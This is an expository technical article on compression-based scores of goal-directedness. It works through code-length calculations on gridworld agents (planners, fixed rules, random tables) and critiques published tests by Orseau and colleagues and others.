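# Testing compression-based measures of goal-directedness on agents whose objectives are known

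## What is a compression-based score, and how can known agents test it?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal. Researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence want to measure it because many of the harms they worry about involve a capable system pursuing a goal nobody intended. One family of proposals uses data compression. Suppose an observer has to record everything a system did. If a record that describes the system as heading for the exit is shorter than one that leaves the exit out, the system counts as goal-directed, and its score is the number of bits saved.

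Before anyone applies such a score to a system whose goals are unknown, it should give sensible results on systems whose goals, if any, are known. These include a program that moves at random, a fixed rule, a route planner, and an agent that learned from a reward the experimenter wrote. Only a few researchers have run such tests, mostly on toy problems.

### A walker on a grid

In one example, a small program called the walker stands on a square of a five-by-five board. The board has a wall around it and an exit in the top right corner. At each step the walker moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the wall leaves it where it was.

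The squares on this board are states and the moves are actions. Together with the probability that each action leads from one state to another, they make up a Markov decision process (MDP). Every move on this board has a certain outcome, but some test grids add a wind that occasionally pushes the walker one square off course. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. A policy that involves no chance is a table with 25 entries, each of which can be any of four moves, so there are 4^25 possible tables, or about a million billion.

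A reward function represents a goal by assigning numbers to states or to transitions between them. If reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, the goal is to reach the exit quickly. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward on average.

### Goals as a way of predicting

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can trace the currents through the hardware (the physical stance), follow the program's instructions (the design stance), or work out which move would be best for winning and predict that the machine will make it (the intentional stance). Against a strong program, the intentional stance is the only one a human opponent can use in practice. For Dennett, the choice of stance is pragmatic,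 and a prediction from goals works equally well whether or not the machine "really" has desires.

Nearly fifty years later, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) formalized two of the stances in *Agents and Devices*. They compare a goal-based description of a system with a goal-free one, a plain mapping from inputs to outputs that they call a "device". On their account, a falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain its parabola directly and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, is better described as an agent. It is entirely reactive, playing at a high level without searching through future positions, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly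 a huge list of weights, while the goal-based description "it wants to win at go" takes six words.

A system can score highly even if nothing inside it plans, and researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because each one only indicates how well some formal model fits the system. The warning is fair, but the measures can still be tested, because a model can fit badly where it ought to fit well.

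### Code length and the score

Information theory measures the length of a description in bits. If a model gives an outcome probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits to record that outcome, so better predictions make the record shorter. For example, suppose ten coin flips give nine heads and one tail. A fair-coin model gives each result a probability of one half, so each flip takes 1 bit and the whole record takes 10. A model that gives heads a probability of 90 per cent uses only 0.15 bits for each head and 3.32 for the tail, or 4.7 bits in all. If the flips had instead given five heads and five tails, the second model would need 17.4 bits, while the fair-coin model would still need 10.

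The observer didn't know in advance that the coin favoured heads. If they chose the 90 per cent model after seeing the flips, from nine options (10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on), anyone decoding the record also needs to know which model they used. Specifying it takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the net saving is 10 − 4.7 − 3.2 = 2.1 bits.

Put a walker in place of the coin and a goal in place of the bias, and the result is the general form of the score:

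score = L(behaviour under the baseline) − [L(goal) + L(behaviour given the goal)]

Here L is code length. The simplest baseline treats all four moves as equally likely, which costs 2 bits a move, so forty moves cost 80 bits. The goal costs whatever it takes to name the reward function: log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits, if the only candidates are "reach this square" for each of the 25. The last term records how the walker's moves depart from good pursuit of that goal, and it needs a model of imperfect pursuit. A common choice is the ε-greedy policy, which takes a best action except on a fraction ε of steps, when it acts at random. Even a faultless walker leaves something to record, because from most squares on the board two different moves lead equally fast to the exit, and it takes a bit to write down which one the walker made. (Some papers use natural logarithms and count in nats; 1 nat is about 1.44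 bits.)

The score also has a Bayesian form. If every description of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, as in the general version of Orseau and colleagues' theory, the logarithm of the odds between two descriptions equals the difference between their total code lengths.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses more familiar measures of performance, including the fraction of runs that end at the goal and the fraction of actions that agree with an optimal policy. Both need the goal as an input, and neither compares the agent's performance with chance. On the five-by-five board, a walker that moves at random agrees with an optimal policy for the corner exit about 42 per cent of the time, averaged over the other 24 squares, but its compression-based score should be zero.

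### Why the goal has to cost something

A compression-based score fails if it leaves out the bits needed to describe the goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward function. For any policy, the proof uses a reward function that gives 0 for each action the policy might take in a given state and −1 for every other action. Following the policy earns a total of 0, the maximum possible, so the policy is optimal. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. Even a fixed table of randomly chosen actions is therefore optimal for a reward function built this way, and it gets the highest score if the bits needed to describe that function aren't counted.

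Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use almost the same construction, a reward of 1 for exactly the action the policy takes and 0 otherwise, and ask how complex it is. A trivial program converts this reward into the policy and back, so writing down one amounts to writing down the other. On the board, the policy table has 25 entries at 2 bits each, so the tailor-made reward takes 50 bits, and the behaviour needs no more bits once the reward is given. Writing the table out directly also takes 50 bits, so the saving is zero, as it should be.

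That cancellation depends on the baseline, though. If the walker follows its dice-made table for 200 steps, the uniform baseline needs 400 bits to encode the moves. The tailor-made reward still needs only 50, because it is encoded once and then predicts every move. The apparent saving of 350 bits comes entirely from the walker's repetition, and it disappears if the baseline also uses a table.

The distinction between goal-based and goal-free descriptions disappears if a goal-free description can be any computer program, because one of those programs can contain a planner and a goal under another name. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, the length of an interpreter for agents. Description lengths also depend on the language. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, switching languages changes complexities only by a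 constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and it can't be ignored on a board where an entire policy fits into 50 bits. A working score therefore has to restrict its goal-free descriptions to simple ones, such as small reactive tables, and its results will depend on the restriction.

Counting the length of a goal's description is one way to exclude goals that merely overfit the behaviour, but there are others. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) agree that any measure needs some way to exclude such goals. They limit what the reward may depend on, for example allowing it to depend on the squares the walker visits but not on the moves it makes. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) favour sparse reward functions, which give reward for only a few states or transitions, as a rough stand-in for reward functions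 with short descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's larger point is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal an agent's goal, because it depends on both the goal and the planner. A walker that values reaching the exit and picks the best moves behaves exactly like one that values being away from the exit and picks the worst moves. The two explanations are about equally complex, so simplicity alone can't choose between them. Compression-based scores mostly avoid this problem by assuming in advance that the planner is competent, with some noise. That assumption is hard to justify for a system of unknown design, but experimenters can check it for a test agent because they wrote the planner.

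### Agents with known objectives

A known-objective agent is a test agent whose goal, or lack of one, the experimenter fixed through its code or training reward. Xu and Rivera remark that ground truth for goal-directedness is hard to establish because definitions vary. They are right if ground truth means a correct number for each agent, but it is easier to rank agents from less to more goal-directed.

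| Agent | How it works | What a sound score should give |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Makes each move with probability 1/4 at every step | Near zero |
| Random fixed table | Draws one move per square by lot at the start and keeps to it | Near zero, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable |
| Constant action | Always moves up | Near zero |
| Reflex | Reacts to what is in front of it, for example by turning at a wall | Near zero |
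| Noisy planner | Computes a best route but moves at random on a fraction ε of steps | Above zero, falling as ε grows |
| Planner | Computes a best route and follows it | The highest score |
| Trained agent | Learns from a reward by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | Close to the planner, if training worked |

The uniform random walker, the random table, the constant action and the reflex are negative controls, and each tests for a different error. The random table exposes scores that treat any regular behaviour as goal-directed. The constant action and the reflex are harder to distinguish from goal-directed agents, because a short goal can describe nearly the same behaviour. For example, a walker that always moves up ends at the top wall, much as it would if its goal were "reach the top row". The table must be random because if the experimenter copied a planner's choices into it,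 the two agents would move identically and no score based only on behaviour could separate them.

Of the agents on the list, trained agents least clearly qualify as having known objectives, because the experimenter knows which reward was used in training but may not know what the agent learned to pursue.

### What counts as passing

The published tests share no common standard. Five requirements seem reasonable, and it is better to fix them before looking at any results.

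1. Negative controls score near zero. "Near" needs a yardstick, and the natural one is the spread of scores across many random walkers, since a short random walk will sometimes look purposeful.
2. The order comes out right, with the planner above the noisy planner, the noisy planner above the controls, and a steady fall as ε rises.
3. The best description names the correct goal. A planner that gets a high score for heading to the wrong corner has passed by accident.
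4. The result holds across random seeds and grid sizes. Raw scores will not stay put: with four moves available, the saving over the uniform baseline can't exceed 2 bits a move, so longer walks leave room for larger totals. The order should hold, and so, roughly, should the saving per move.
5. The result survives reasonable changes of baseline. The walker that always moves up may look strongly goal-directed next to uniform guessing and not at all next to a small reactive table, but the planner should stay ahead of the controls under both. On an open board even this asks too much, because "up until the wall, then right" is a perfectly good route to the exit and also a reflex. A fair test needs obstacles.

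Researchers have tried three estimators on agents whose construction or training they controlled. Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a walk came from an agent pursuing one of a few candidate goals rather than from a reactive device. MacDermott and colleagues define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better the best-fitting noisy optimiser of a utility function (their term for a reward function) predicts a policy than uniform guessing does. Xu and Rivera generate policies at random or by solving for randomly drawn dense or sparse rewards, then train a classifier to tell two of these sources apart. Their score is the classifier's odds that a policy came from the more goal-directed source.

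## What should a planner, a fixed rule and a random table score in a small gridworld?

An eight-by-eight grid is small enough to score by hand, but a measure can still give wrong scores on it. This grid has no obstacles, and the walk ends at the goal square, so the walker's policy table has 63 entries. The uniform baseline uses 2 bits a move, or 126 bits in total, and a description in terms of goals has to be shorter than that.

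The observer here sees the whole table, with each square counted once. This is about the easiest case for a score, because none of the behaviour is hidden and the starting square can't matter. A real observer usually sees only a walk, which might cross a dozen squares.

### A planner that draws lots

The goal is in the fifth column of the fifth row, just off the centre. The planner works out the shortest route from every square and writes the first move into the table. Where two moves are equally good, it picks one at random and keeps that choice.

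The goal-based code must first specify the goal, which takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits because there are 64 squares to choose from. Orseau and colleagues needed only 2 bits in their experiments because they considered four goals. Counting every square has a precedent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to a grid and gave each accessible square equal weight as a possible goal.

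Next comes the allowance for mistakes. The model of the walker is an ε-greedy policy, in a version where a slip always means a move that is not among the best. Nobody tells the observer what ε is. Orseau and colleagues deal with this by averaging the probability of the behaviour over all values of ε from 0 to 1, with equal weight, and the average has a simple form. It gives the same code length as this recipe: record how many of the 63 moves were slips, then which squares they were on, then which move the walker made out of those that were equally good or equally bad. For k slips the whole bill is

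cost = log₂ 64 (the goal) + log₂ 64 (the number of slips, from 0 to 63) + log₂ C(63, k) (where they are) + the choices among equivalent moves

where C(63, k) is the number of ways to pick k squares out of 63.

This planner never slips, so the third term is zero. Specifying the goal takes 6 bits, and recording that the number of slips is zero takes another 6. The rest of the description records how the planner breaks ties. From a square in the goal's row or column, only one move is best. From any other square, one horizontal and one vertical move are equally good, and recording the planner's choice takes 1 bit. Wherever the goal sits, 7 × 7 = 49 squares lie outside its row and column, so the ties take 49 bits. The total is 61 bits, a saving of 65.

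That gives a planner that makes no mistakes about one bit per square, out of a possible two. Ties between equally good moves account for most of the difference. The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose has a similar ceiling, which a policy reaches if it is the only optimal one. Six slips scattered over the grid also add about 28 bits to the description, nearly all of them needed to specify where the slips are.

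### A walker that always goes right

A table with "right" in every square is made without a goal, but the goal-based code still has to describe it using one. The goal that fits best is a square on the right-hand edge. "Right" is a best move towards that square from all 56 squares in the other seven columns. In the remaining seven squares on the edge, the walker pushes against the wall where a goal-seeker would go up or down, and the code must record these moves as slips.

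The description takes 6 bits for the goal, 6 for the number of slips, 29 for their location, 49 for ties and 11 for which of three wrong moves the walker made on each of the seven squares. The total is about 101 bits, so the walker appears to save 25 bits compared with uniform guessing. By this measure, a walker with no goal scores the same as a planner that slips on only ten squares.

Orseau and colleagues add up the probabilities over all goals instead of naming a single one, but here that makes the false credit slightly larger. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) notes, following a standard textbook result, that a code that sums in this way is never longer than one that names the best candidate first. All eight squares on the right-hand edge fit equally well, so the sum shortens the code by log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For the planner, the sum changes almost nothing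 because only one goal fits.

The problem is the baseline, uniform guessing, which describes a walker that always makes the same move very poorly. A goal-free code can do far better by learning how often each move occurs. A simple version sets the probability of a move to the number of times it has already occurred plus one, divided by the number of moves so far plus four. The first "right" takes 2 bits because all four moves start out equally likely. The second has probability 2/5 and takes 1.3 bits, the tenth takes 0.4, and the last takes 0.07. All 63 together take 15.5 bits.

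The total doesn't depend on the order of the squares, and it can also be calculated in two steps. There are 45,760 ways for four counts to add up to 63, and the code treats them as equally likely, so stating the counts takes 15.5 bits. The remaining bits specify which arrangement of the moves occurred, and none are needed when all the moves are the same, because there is only one arrangement. This is a single-context version of Orseau and colleagues' device model, which keeps a separate set of counts for each of the 24 combinations of the walker's last move and the kind of square in front of it.

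Describing the walker's actions with the goal "reach the right-hand edge" takes 86 bits more than this baseline. The comparison correctly identifies the walker as a fixed rule, by a large margin.

### A random table

The third table has a randomly chosen move, out of the four possible, for each square. For a typical goal, about half the moves in the 49 tied squares and about a quarter of those in the other 14 will be best moves by chance. That makes about 28 best moves and 35 slips.

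Specifying where 35 slips are takes 59 bits, close to the maximum for any number of slips. The goal and the number of slips take another 12 bits, the choices in the tied squares take 49, and the wrong moves elsewhere take 17. The goal-based code therefore takes about 137 bits, 11 more than uniform guessing, so including a goal and a slip rate doesn't shorten the description. An observer who tries all 64 goals will find some that fit slightly better than this one by luck.

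The goal-free code also does badly. If the four moves appear about equally often, it needs 15.5 bits for the counts and 117 for the arrangement, a total of 132.5. Neither description therefore beats plain guessing, which is the correct result for a random table. But the result is correct only because each square is counted once, rather than every time a long walk visits it.

### Moving the goal

So far the codes have worked well, provided the observer compares the goal-based code with both baselines. But the goal was near the centre. In the next example, it is in the top right corner and the planner is otherwise unchanged.

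The goal-based code is still 61 bits long, since there are still 49 tied squares and no slips. The goal-free code gets much shorter because a planner heading for the top right corner never goes left or down, so only two moves appear in its table, about equally often. The counts take 15.5 bits and the arrangement about 60, for a total of 75. The goal-based code's lead over the goal-free code shrinks to 14 bits.

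With the goal near the centre, the planner needs all four moves in fairly even proportions, and the goal-free code has a length of 132, which is worse than uniform guessing. The planner is equally competent in both cases, and its goal is equally simple. The only difference is how evenly it uses the four moves overall, ignoring which square each move belongs to.

With equal prior weight on the two descriptions, a lead of fourteen bits means odds of about 18,000 to one that the walker is an agent. But the lead grows more slowly than the number of squares. On a twenty-by-twenty grid with the goal in the corner, it is about 39 bits over 399 squares, less than half as much per square as before.

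### Breaking ties by rule

When two moves were equally good, the planner chose between them at random, and the goal-based code assumes this. Orseau and colleagues define their ideal agent as one that picks among the best actions with equal probability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses the same convention for its reference policy. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) calls the assumption natural but notes that an agent might break ties by a fixed method.

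Real planners very often have a fixed preference among equally short paths. *Jump Point Search Pathfinding in 4-connected Grids* (Baum, 2025) describes a route planner that always prefers horizontal moves to vertical ones when the order makes no difference. This makes the search more efficient, because an open map contains many equally short paths and a planner that sticks to one ordering doesn't have to keep track of the others. On an empty map of 500 by 500 squares, Baum's planner never had more than two squares waiting in its queue, while standard A* had up to 1,495.

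A program can also have a tie rule that nobody chose. Planners written in Python commonly pick the highest-valued action with NumPy's argmax function, which, according to its documentation, returns the first when several values tie for highest. If the programmer happened to list the actions as up, down, left, right, the planner will move vertically whenever a vertical and a horizontal move tie.

If the planner with the corner goal breaks ties by moving horizontally first, its table has "right" in all 56 squares outside the last column and "up" in the seven squares below the goal. Every move is still a best move. The goal-based code still uses 49 bits for ties, because it treats the two best moves as equally likely even though the planner always breaks ties the same way. Its total therefore stays at 61 bits. The goal-free code needs 15.5 bits for the counts (56 rights and 7 ups) and 29 for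 their arrangement, or 44.5 bits in total.

So the goal-free code is 16.5 bits shorter. An observer who started with even odds would now give odds of roughly 90,000 to one that the agent is a fixed rule, even though it is a planner that computed a shortest route from every square and made no mistakes.

The problem gets worse on a larger grid. At twenty by twenty, the goal-based code takes 378 bits and the goal-free code about 130, because the number of ties grows with the grid's area while the number of exceptions to "right" grows only with the length of its side. More data of this kind would therefore make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

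The effect of tie-breaking also depends on where the goal is placed. The goal-based code takes 61 bits for every planner below, and the figures for random tie-breaking assume that each tied action is chosen about equally often.

| Position of the goal | Goal-free code, random ties | Goal-free code, horizontal first |
|---|---|---|
| Top right corner | 75 bits | 44.5 bits |
| Right-hand edge, fifth row | 103 bits | 50 bits |
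| Fifth column, fifth row | 132 bits | 102 bits |

With the goal near the centre, the horizontal-first planner is again clearly ahead, by 41 bits. It has to go right from some squares and left from others, and the goal-free code has no information about which direction each square requires.

### The scores side by side

| Walker | Goal-based code | Goal-free code | Saved against uniform (126 bits) | Saved against goal-free code |
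|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, central goal, random ties | 61.0 | 131.6 | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Planner, corner goal, random ties | 61.0 | 75.2 | 65.0 | 14.2 |
| Planner, corner goal, horizontal first | 61.0 | 44.5 | 65.0 | −16.5 |
| Always right | 101.1 | 15.5 | 24.9 | −85.6 |
| Random table, typical goal | 136.8 | 132.5 | −10.8 | −4.3 |

Neither of the last two columns is satisfactory. Measured against uniform guessing, the three planners tie for the highest score, as they should, but "always right" scores 25 bits for a goal it doesn't have. Measured against the goal-free code, "always right" scores lowest, but one of the planners scores below the random table. Which walker looks more goal-directed depends on the baseline, where the experimenter put the goal and how the planner breaks ties.

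The last of these is the hardest to defend. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that when an optimal policy divides its choices among several best actions, the proportions would not normally be expected to carry any information about the reward. The 49 bits for ties therefore come from how the planner breaks ties and have nothing to do with its goal. Yet they determine the verdict, because only one of the two codes can exploit the planner's tie-breaking.

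### Letting the goal-based code know about ties

The obvious repair is to add tie rules to the goal-based code. Suppose it can specify random ties, horizontal first or vertical first, which takes 1.6 bits. Encoding the horizontal-first planner then takes 6 bits for the goal, 6 for the absence of slips and 1.6 for the tie rule. The total is 13.6 bits, 31 fewer than the goal-free code needs. For the planner with random ties, the change adds 1.6 bits to the goal-based code and has no other effect.

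If the tie rule might be only a tendency, the code can estimate it by counting, just as the goal-free code estimates how often each move occurs. The horizontal-first planner then takes about 18 bits to encode, slightly more than with named rules, but this version would also work for a planner that goes horizontally nine times out of ten.

Adding tie rules also lets the goal-based code describe "always right" as a walker that heads for the right-hand edge, moves horizontally first and slips on seven squares. This shortens its goal-based description from 101 bits to 54 and raises its saving over uniform guessing from 25 bits to 72, more than the 63 bits that the planner with random ties now saves. A richer set of goal-based descriptions makes all regular behaviour, including that of a fixed rule, score as more goal-directed against uniform guessing. The goal-free code still describes "always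 right" in only 15.5 bits, so comparing the two codes correctly classifies it as not goal-directed. A test that includes tie rules therefore needs a baseline besides uniform guessing.

We can also improve the goal-free code by giving it two sets of counts, one for squares with a wall immediately to the right and one for all other squares. The horizontal-first planner with the corner goal always goes up in the first group and right in the second, so the goal-free code now needs only 22 bits. The planner's lead, with tie rules included, falls from 31 bits to 8.

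Refining the codes further would gain little here, because on an open board a fixed rule can also produce this planner's route. A tester who wants to distinguish the planner from a fixed rule would do better to change the grid, by adding obstacles and placing the goal away from the edges so that the planner needs all four moves.

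## Does the agent-versus-device probability sort hand-made behaviours correctly?

Most parts of the codes for the eight-by-eight grid come from Orseau and colleagues, who designed them to score walks rather than whole policy tables. Their grid has walls, corridors and four stationary balloons (red, green, blue and magenta), and a yellow triangle moves through it one square at a time. They produced six walks by choosing the triangle's moves themselves or, in one case, at random. For each walk, they computed the probability that the triangle is an agent pursuing a balloon rather than a device that only reacts to what is in front of it.

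### Two ways to predict a walk

The devices are the ones with 24 contexts from the previous section. Each context pairs the triangle's last move with the kind of cell ahead, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons. A deterministic device is a table that lists one move for each context, so there are 4^24 such devices, or about 280 trillion.

The observer doesn't know which table the triangle follows, so the device model averages over all of them, including tables that give probabilities instead of fixed moves. This average reduces to the counting rule from the eight-by-eight grid, applied to each context separately. Encoding the first move in any context takes ln 4, or 1.39, nats, and encoding n identical moves in the same context takes ln[(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)/6] nats. Six identical moves therefore take 4.4 nats, compared with 8.3 nats under uniform guessing.

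The agent model has four candidate goals, one per balloon. For each goal, a program solves the MDP with a reward only for reaching that balloon, which gives the best moves from every square. The model then calculates the probability that an ε-greedy agent with that goal would produce the walk, averaging over slip rates as before. Finally, it averages the four probabilities with equal weight.

Bayes' rule turns the two code lengths into a probability. If both descriptions start with a prior probability of one half,

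P(agent | walk) = 1 / (1 + e^(L_agent − L_device))

where L is the code length in nats. If the agent code is 1 nat shorter, the probability of an agent is 73 per cent. A lead of 3 nats gives 95 per cent, and 7 nats give 99.9.

### Six walks

Orseau and colleagues state the number of steps for three of the walks, and for these the table includes the cost of uniform guessing.

| Walk | Steps | Uniform | Device | Agent | More probable label |
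|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 25 | 34.7 | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | not stated | – | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 66 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Following walls | not stated | – | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing goals midway | not stated | – | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves | 100 | 138.6 | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

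Circling is the easiest case. A loop of four moves uses four contexts and always makes the same move in each, so the counting rule would need about 18.1 nats for 25 steps, close to the published 18.0. Treating a balloon as the goal doesn't explain the loop, because the triangle moves away from each balloon about as often as towards it. The agent code is nearly 3 nats longer than a code based on uniform guessing, and the odds in favour of a device are almost 300 million to one.

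The direct walk to the magenta balloon gets the opposite label, but by a smaller margin. The agent code leads by 6.85 nats, or odds of about 940 to one. An observer who initially thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents would be undecided. The margin is small because a device can also describe a walk along a corridor fairly well. Usually the cell ahead is empty and the triangle repeats its last move, a pattern the counting rule learns quickly.

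On the slow route, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would be enough. A move away from the balloon wastes two steps, one going and one coming back, and a bump into a wall wastes one, so the triangle makes at least 15 mistakes. Recording where even 15 mistakes occur among the 66 steps takes 33 nats. The agent code still saves 19.5 nats over uniform guessing, compared with 8 for the device code. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to how hard the blue balloon is to reach, since a triangle that only reacted to walls would be unlikely to get there.

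The agent code's lead on this walk is 11.5 nats, larger than on the direct one, so the clumsy walker gets a higher probability of being an agent than the efficient walker. That is reasonable for a probability, since a longer walk to a more distant balloon provides more evidence. But the probability can't measure how goal-directed a walker is, because a sound measure would rank the efficient walker above the clumsy one.

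The wall-follower goes straight until it meets a wall and then turns. Orseau and colleagues remark that this reactive rule is so simple that it weakens the temptation to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls. Their results can't show which description is better, because "avoid walls" isn't among the agent model's four goals. The low agent probability shows only that the triangle isn't heading for a balloon. The published result also contains an error, because it gives the gap between the two code lengths as 17.24 nats, while subtracting one length from the other gives 25.46. The wall-follower looks more like an agent than the circling triangle does if the gap is 17.24 and less like one if it is 25.46, but either gap is large enough to classify it clearly as a device.

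### Letting the agent change its mind

In the remaining deliberate walk, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. (The abandoned balloon seems to be the blue one, although one sentence of the paper has magenta. The published goal probabilities make magenta unlikely from the third step.) An agent with a single fixed goal would have to make many slips to walk like this, so the walk takes 92.1 nats to encode under the ordinary agent model, compared with 64.5 under the device model. The observer would therefore conclude, with odds of about a trillion to one, that the triangle is a device.

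Orseau and colleagues therefore give the agent model a switching prior, a technique from data compression. At step t, the prior assigns probability 1/(t+1) to a change of goal and t/(t+1) to no change. For a walker that never changes its goal, this adds at most ln(T+1) nats to the code length over T steps, which is 4.6 nats for a hundred steps. Each actual change adds about ln(t+1) nats, plus ln 4 to specify the new balloon, so a change at step 30 adds roughly 5 nats. The formula that averages over all slip rates doesn't combine well with switching, so this version uses 50 evenly spaced slip rates instead.

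With switching allowed, the agent code falls to 30.3 nats, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The goal probabilities over time also look sensible: while the triangle is in the first corridor, the probability is close to zero for magenta and similar for the other balloons. After the turn, the goal is uncertain again, and green becomes the clear favourite only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

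The triangle's moves are the same in both calculations. Near-certainty in one direction became near-certainty in the other because the experimenters added one sensible feature to the agent model. They knew this walk needed the feature because they had designed the walk. Choosing between the two versions afterwards would carry a penalty of only ln 2, or 0.7 nats, so the choice doesn't undermine this particular result. But an observer of an unfamiliar system wouldn't know which feature to add, and couldn't tell from odds of a trillion to one that the list of models is missing something.

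### One hundred random steps

For the random walk, both codes are longer than a uniform-guessing code, the device code by 3.0 nats and the agent code by 5.5, so neither model compresses the behaviour. But the calculation considers only two options, agent and device, so the 2.5-nat gap becomes a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device.

Each model can imitate random guessing, but needs extra nats to do so. A device can have equal frequencies in every context, but the counting rule has to learn them separately for each of the eight contexts that came up. An agent can slip very often, and Orseau and colleagues report that the best-fitting slip rate was around 0.6. But a random mover picks a best move a quarter of the time on squares that have one and half the time on squares that have two, and no single slip rate matches both. The label therefore depends on which model needs fewer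 extra nats.

The triangle could easily have been labelled "agent" instead. Orseau and colleagues publish how many times each move occurred in each context, and applying the counting rule to these counts gives a device code of exactly 141.64 nats. (The counts add up to 99, presumably because the first move has no predecessor. Uniform guessing needs 137.2 nats for 99 moves, slightly less than the device code.) In one context, a wall ahead after a move up, the triangle went right all four times. If it had gone a different way each time and nothing else had changed, the device code would have been 144.8 nats long, and "agent" would have been the more probable label.

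The obvious remedy is to add a third option, "neither", which gives every move a probability of one quarter. If the three descriptions start with equal weight, the random walk is rated 95 per cent "neither", 5 per cent "device" and less than 1 per cent "agent". For the circling triangle and the slow route, the probability of "neither" is less than one in ten million, so their labels don't change.

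The original answer of "device" was correct in the sense of "not an agent", since a machine that rolls dice is a device. But "device" then covers both a triangle whose rule the observer has found and one about which the observer has learned nothing, and the observer has a basis for predicting the next move only in the first case. A probability split between two models measures only which fits better, so one model's probability can be high even when both fit badly.

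Xu and Rivera instead leave out the devices, meaning simple reactive rules. When they translate their score into Orseau and colleagues' formula, they replace the devices with policies drawn uniformly at random, and they call this a rough approximation. They therefore compare agents only with policies that are neither agents nor devices. A fixed rule can then get credit for having a goal just by looking less random than a random policy.

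Uniform guessing would detect only patternless behaviour. A triangle that travels between two unmarked squares by a complicated route has a lot of structure but might fit neither the balloons nor the 24 contexts. A general-purpose sequence predictor would be a better third option for such cases. If its code were the shortest of the three, the observer would know that the walk had structure that neither the agent model nor the device model had captured.

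### One walk of each kind

All six labels match what the experimenters intended once the agent model can switch goals. The same people wrote the models and chose the walks, which weakens this evidence. They made only one walk of each kind, so the results don't show how often another random walk or slow route would get a different label. None of the walks came from a trained agent or a planner running on its own, so the only objective behind the moves was the one the experimenters had in mind.

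The agent model's task was also easy because the correct balloon was always on its list of four. MacDermott and colleagues say the method uses a Solomonoff prior, which covers every computable goal and favours those with short programs. This accurately describes the general theory, but nobody can compute such a prior, and the experiments used four equally weighted goals. The experiments also restricted the devices to 24 contexts, which keeps them from containing an interpreter for agents.

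*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. The first is that some systems make so few choices that their behaviour can't be compressed. A mouse that goes left or right once produces a record of 0.69 nats, and describing the mouse as seeking cheese can't shorten it. Repeated observation helps, as the longer walks show. The second, more serious objection is that a compression-based score depends only on what a system actually does, so it may attribute a goal to something that serves the goal by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Kenton and colleagues instead call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. The six walks can't test for this, because the balloons stay in place throughout.

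### Later tests of the same idea

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the six walks. The closest thing to one is a test by Langosco and colleagues, for which Orseau himself ran the calculations. They wanted to distinguish two ways a trained policy can fail in a new environment. It may competently pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization, or it may stop doing anything sensible. They say a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward and the agent model gives its walks a higher probability than the device model does.

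To check the definition, they scored scripted paths on a 20-by-20 grid, without the switching prior.

| Scripted path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the usual goal | 20.8 | 5.7 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | 0.9999 |
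| Random moves after an unfamiliar start | 69 | 72 | 0.067 |

The agent model treated every accessible square as a possible goal, so it no longer depended on a short list of marked targets. The score still needs to be read alongside other information, because the path to the old location and the path to the real goal get the same probability, and only the reward distinguishes them.

The last row has the same problem as the random walk. The script makes 50 random moves unless it crosses a memorised route, which it then follows to the goal. Fifty random moves take 69.3 nats to encode under uniform guessing, so neither model compresses them, and a "neither" option would receive nearly half the probability. The label matters more here than in the original experiment, because if the agent code had been a few nats shorter by chance, the definition would have classed aimless wandering as the competent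 pursuit of a wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues trained real agents for the rest of their study but didn't compute the two probabilities for those agents. They describe the definition as limited in practice because a useful prior over goals is hard to specify and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

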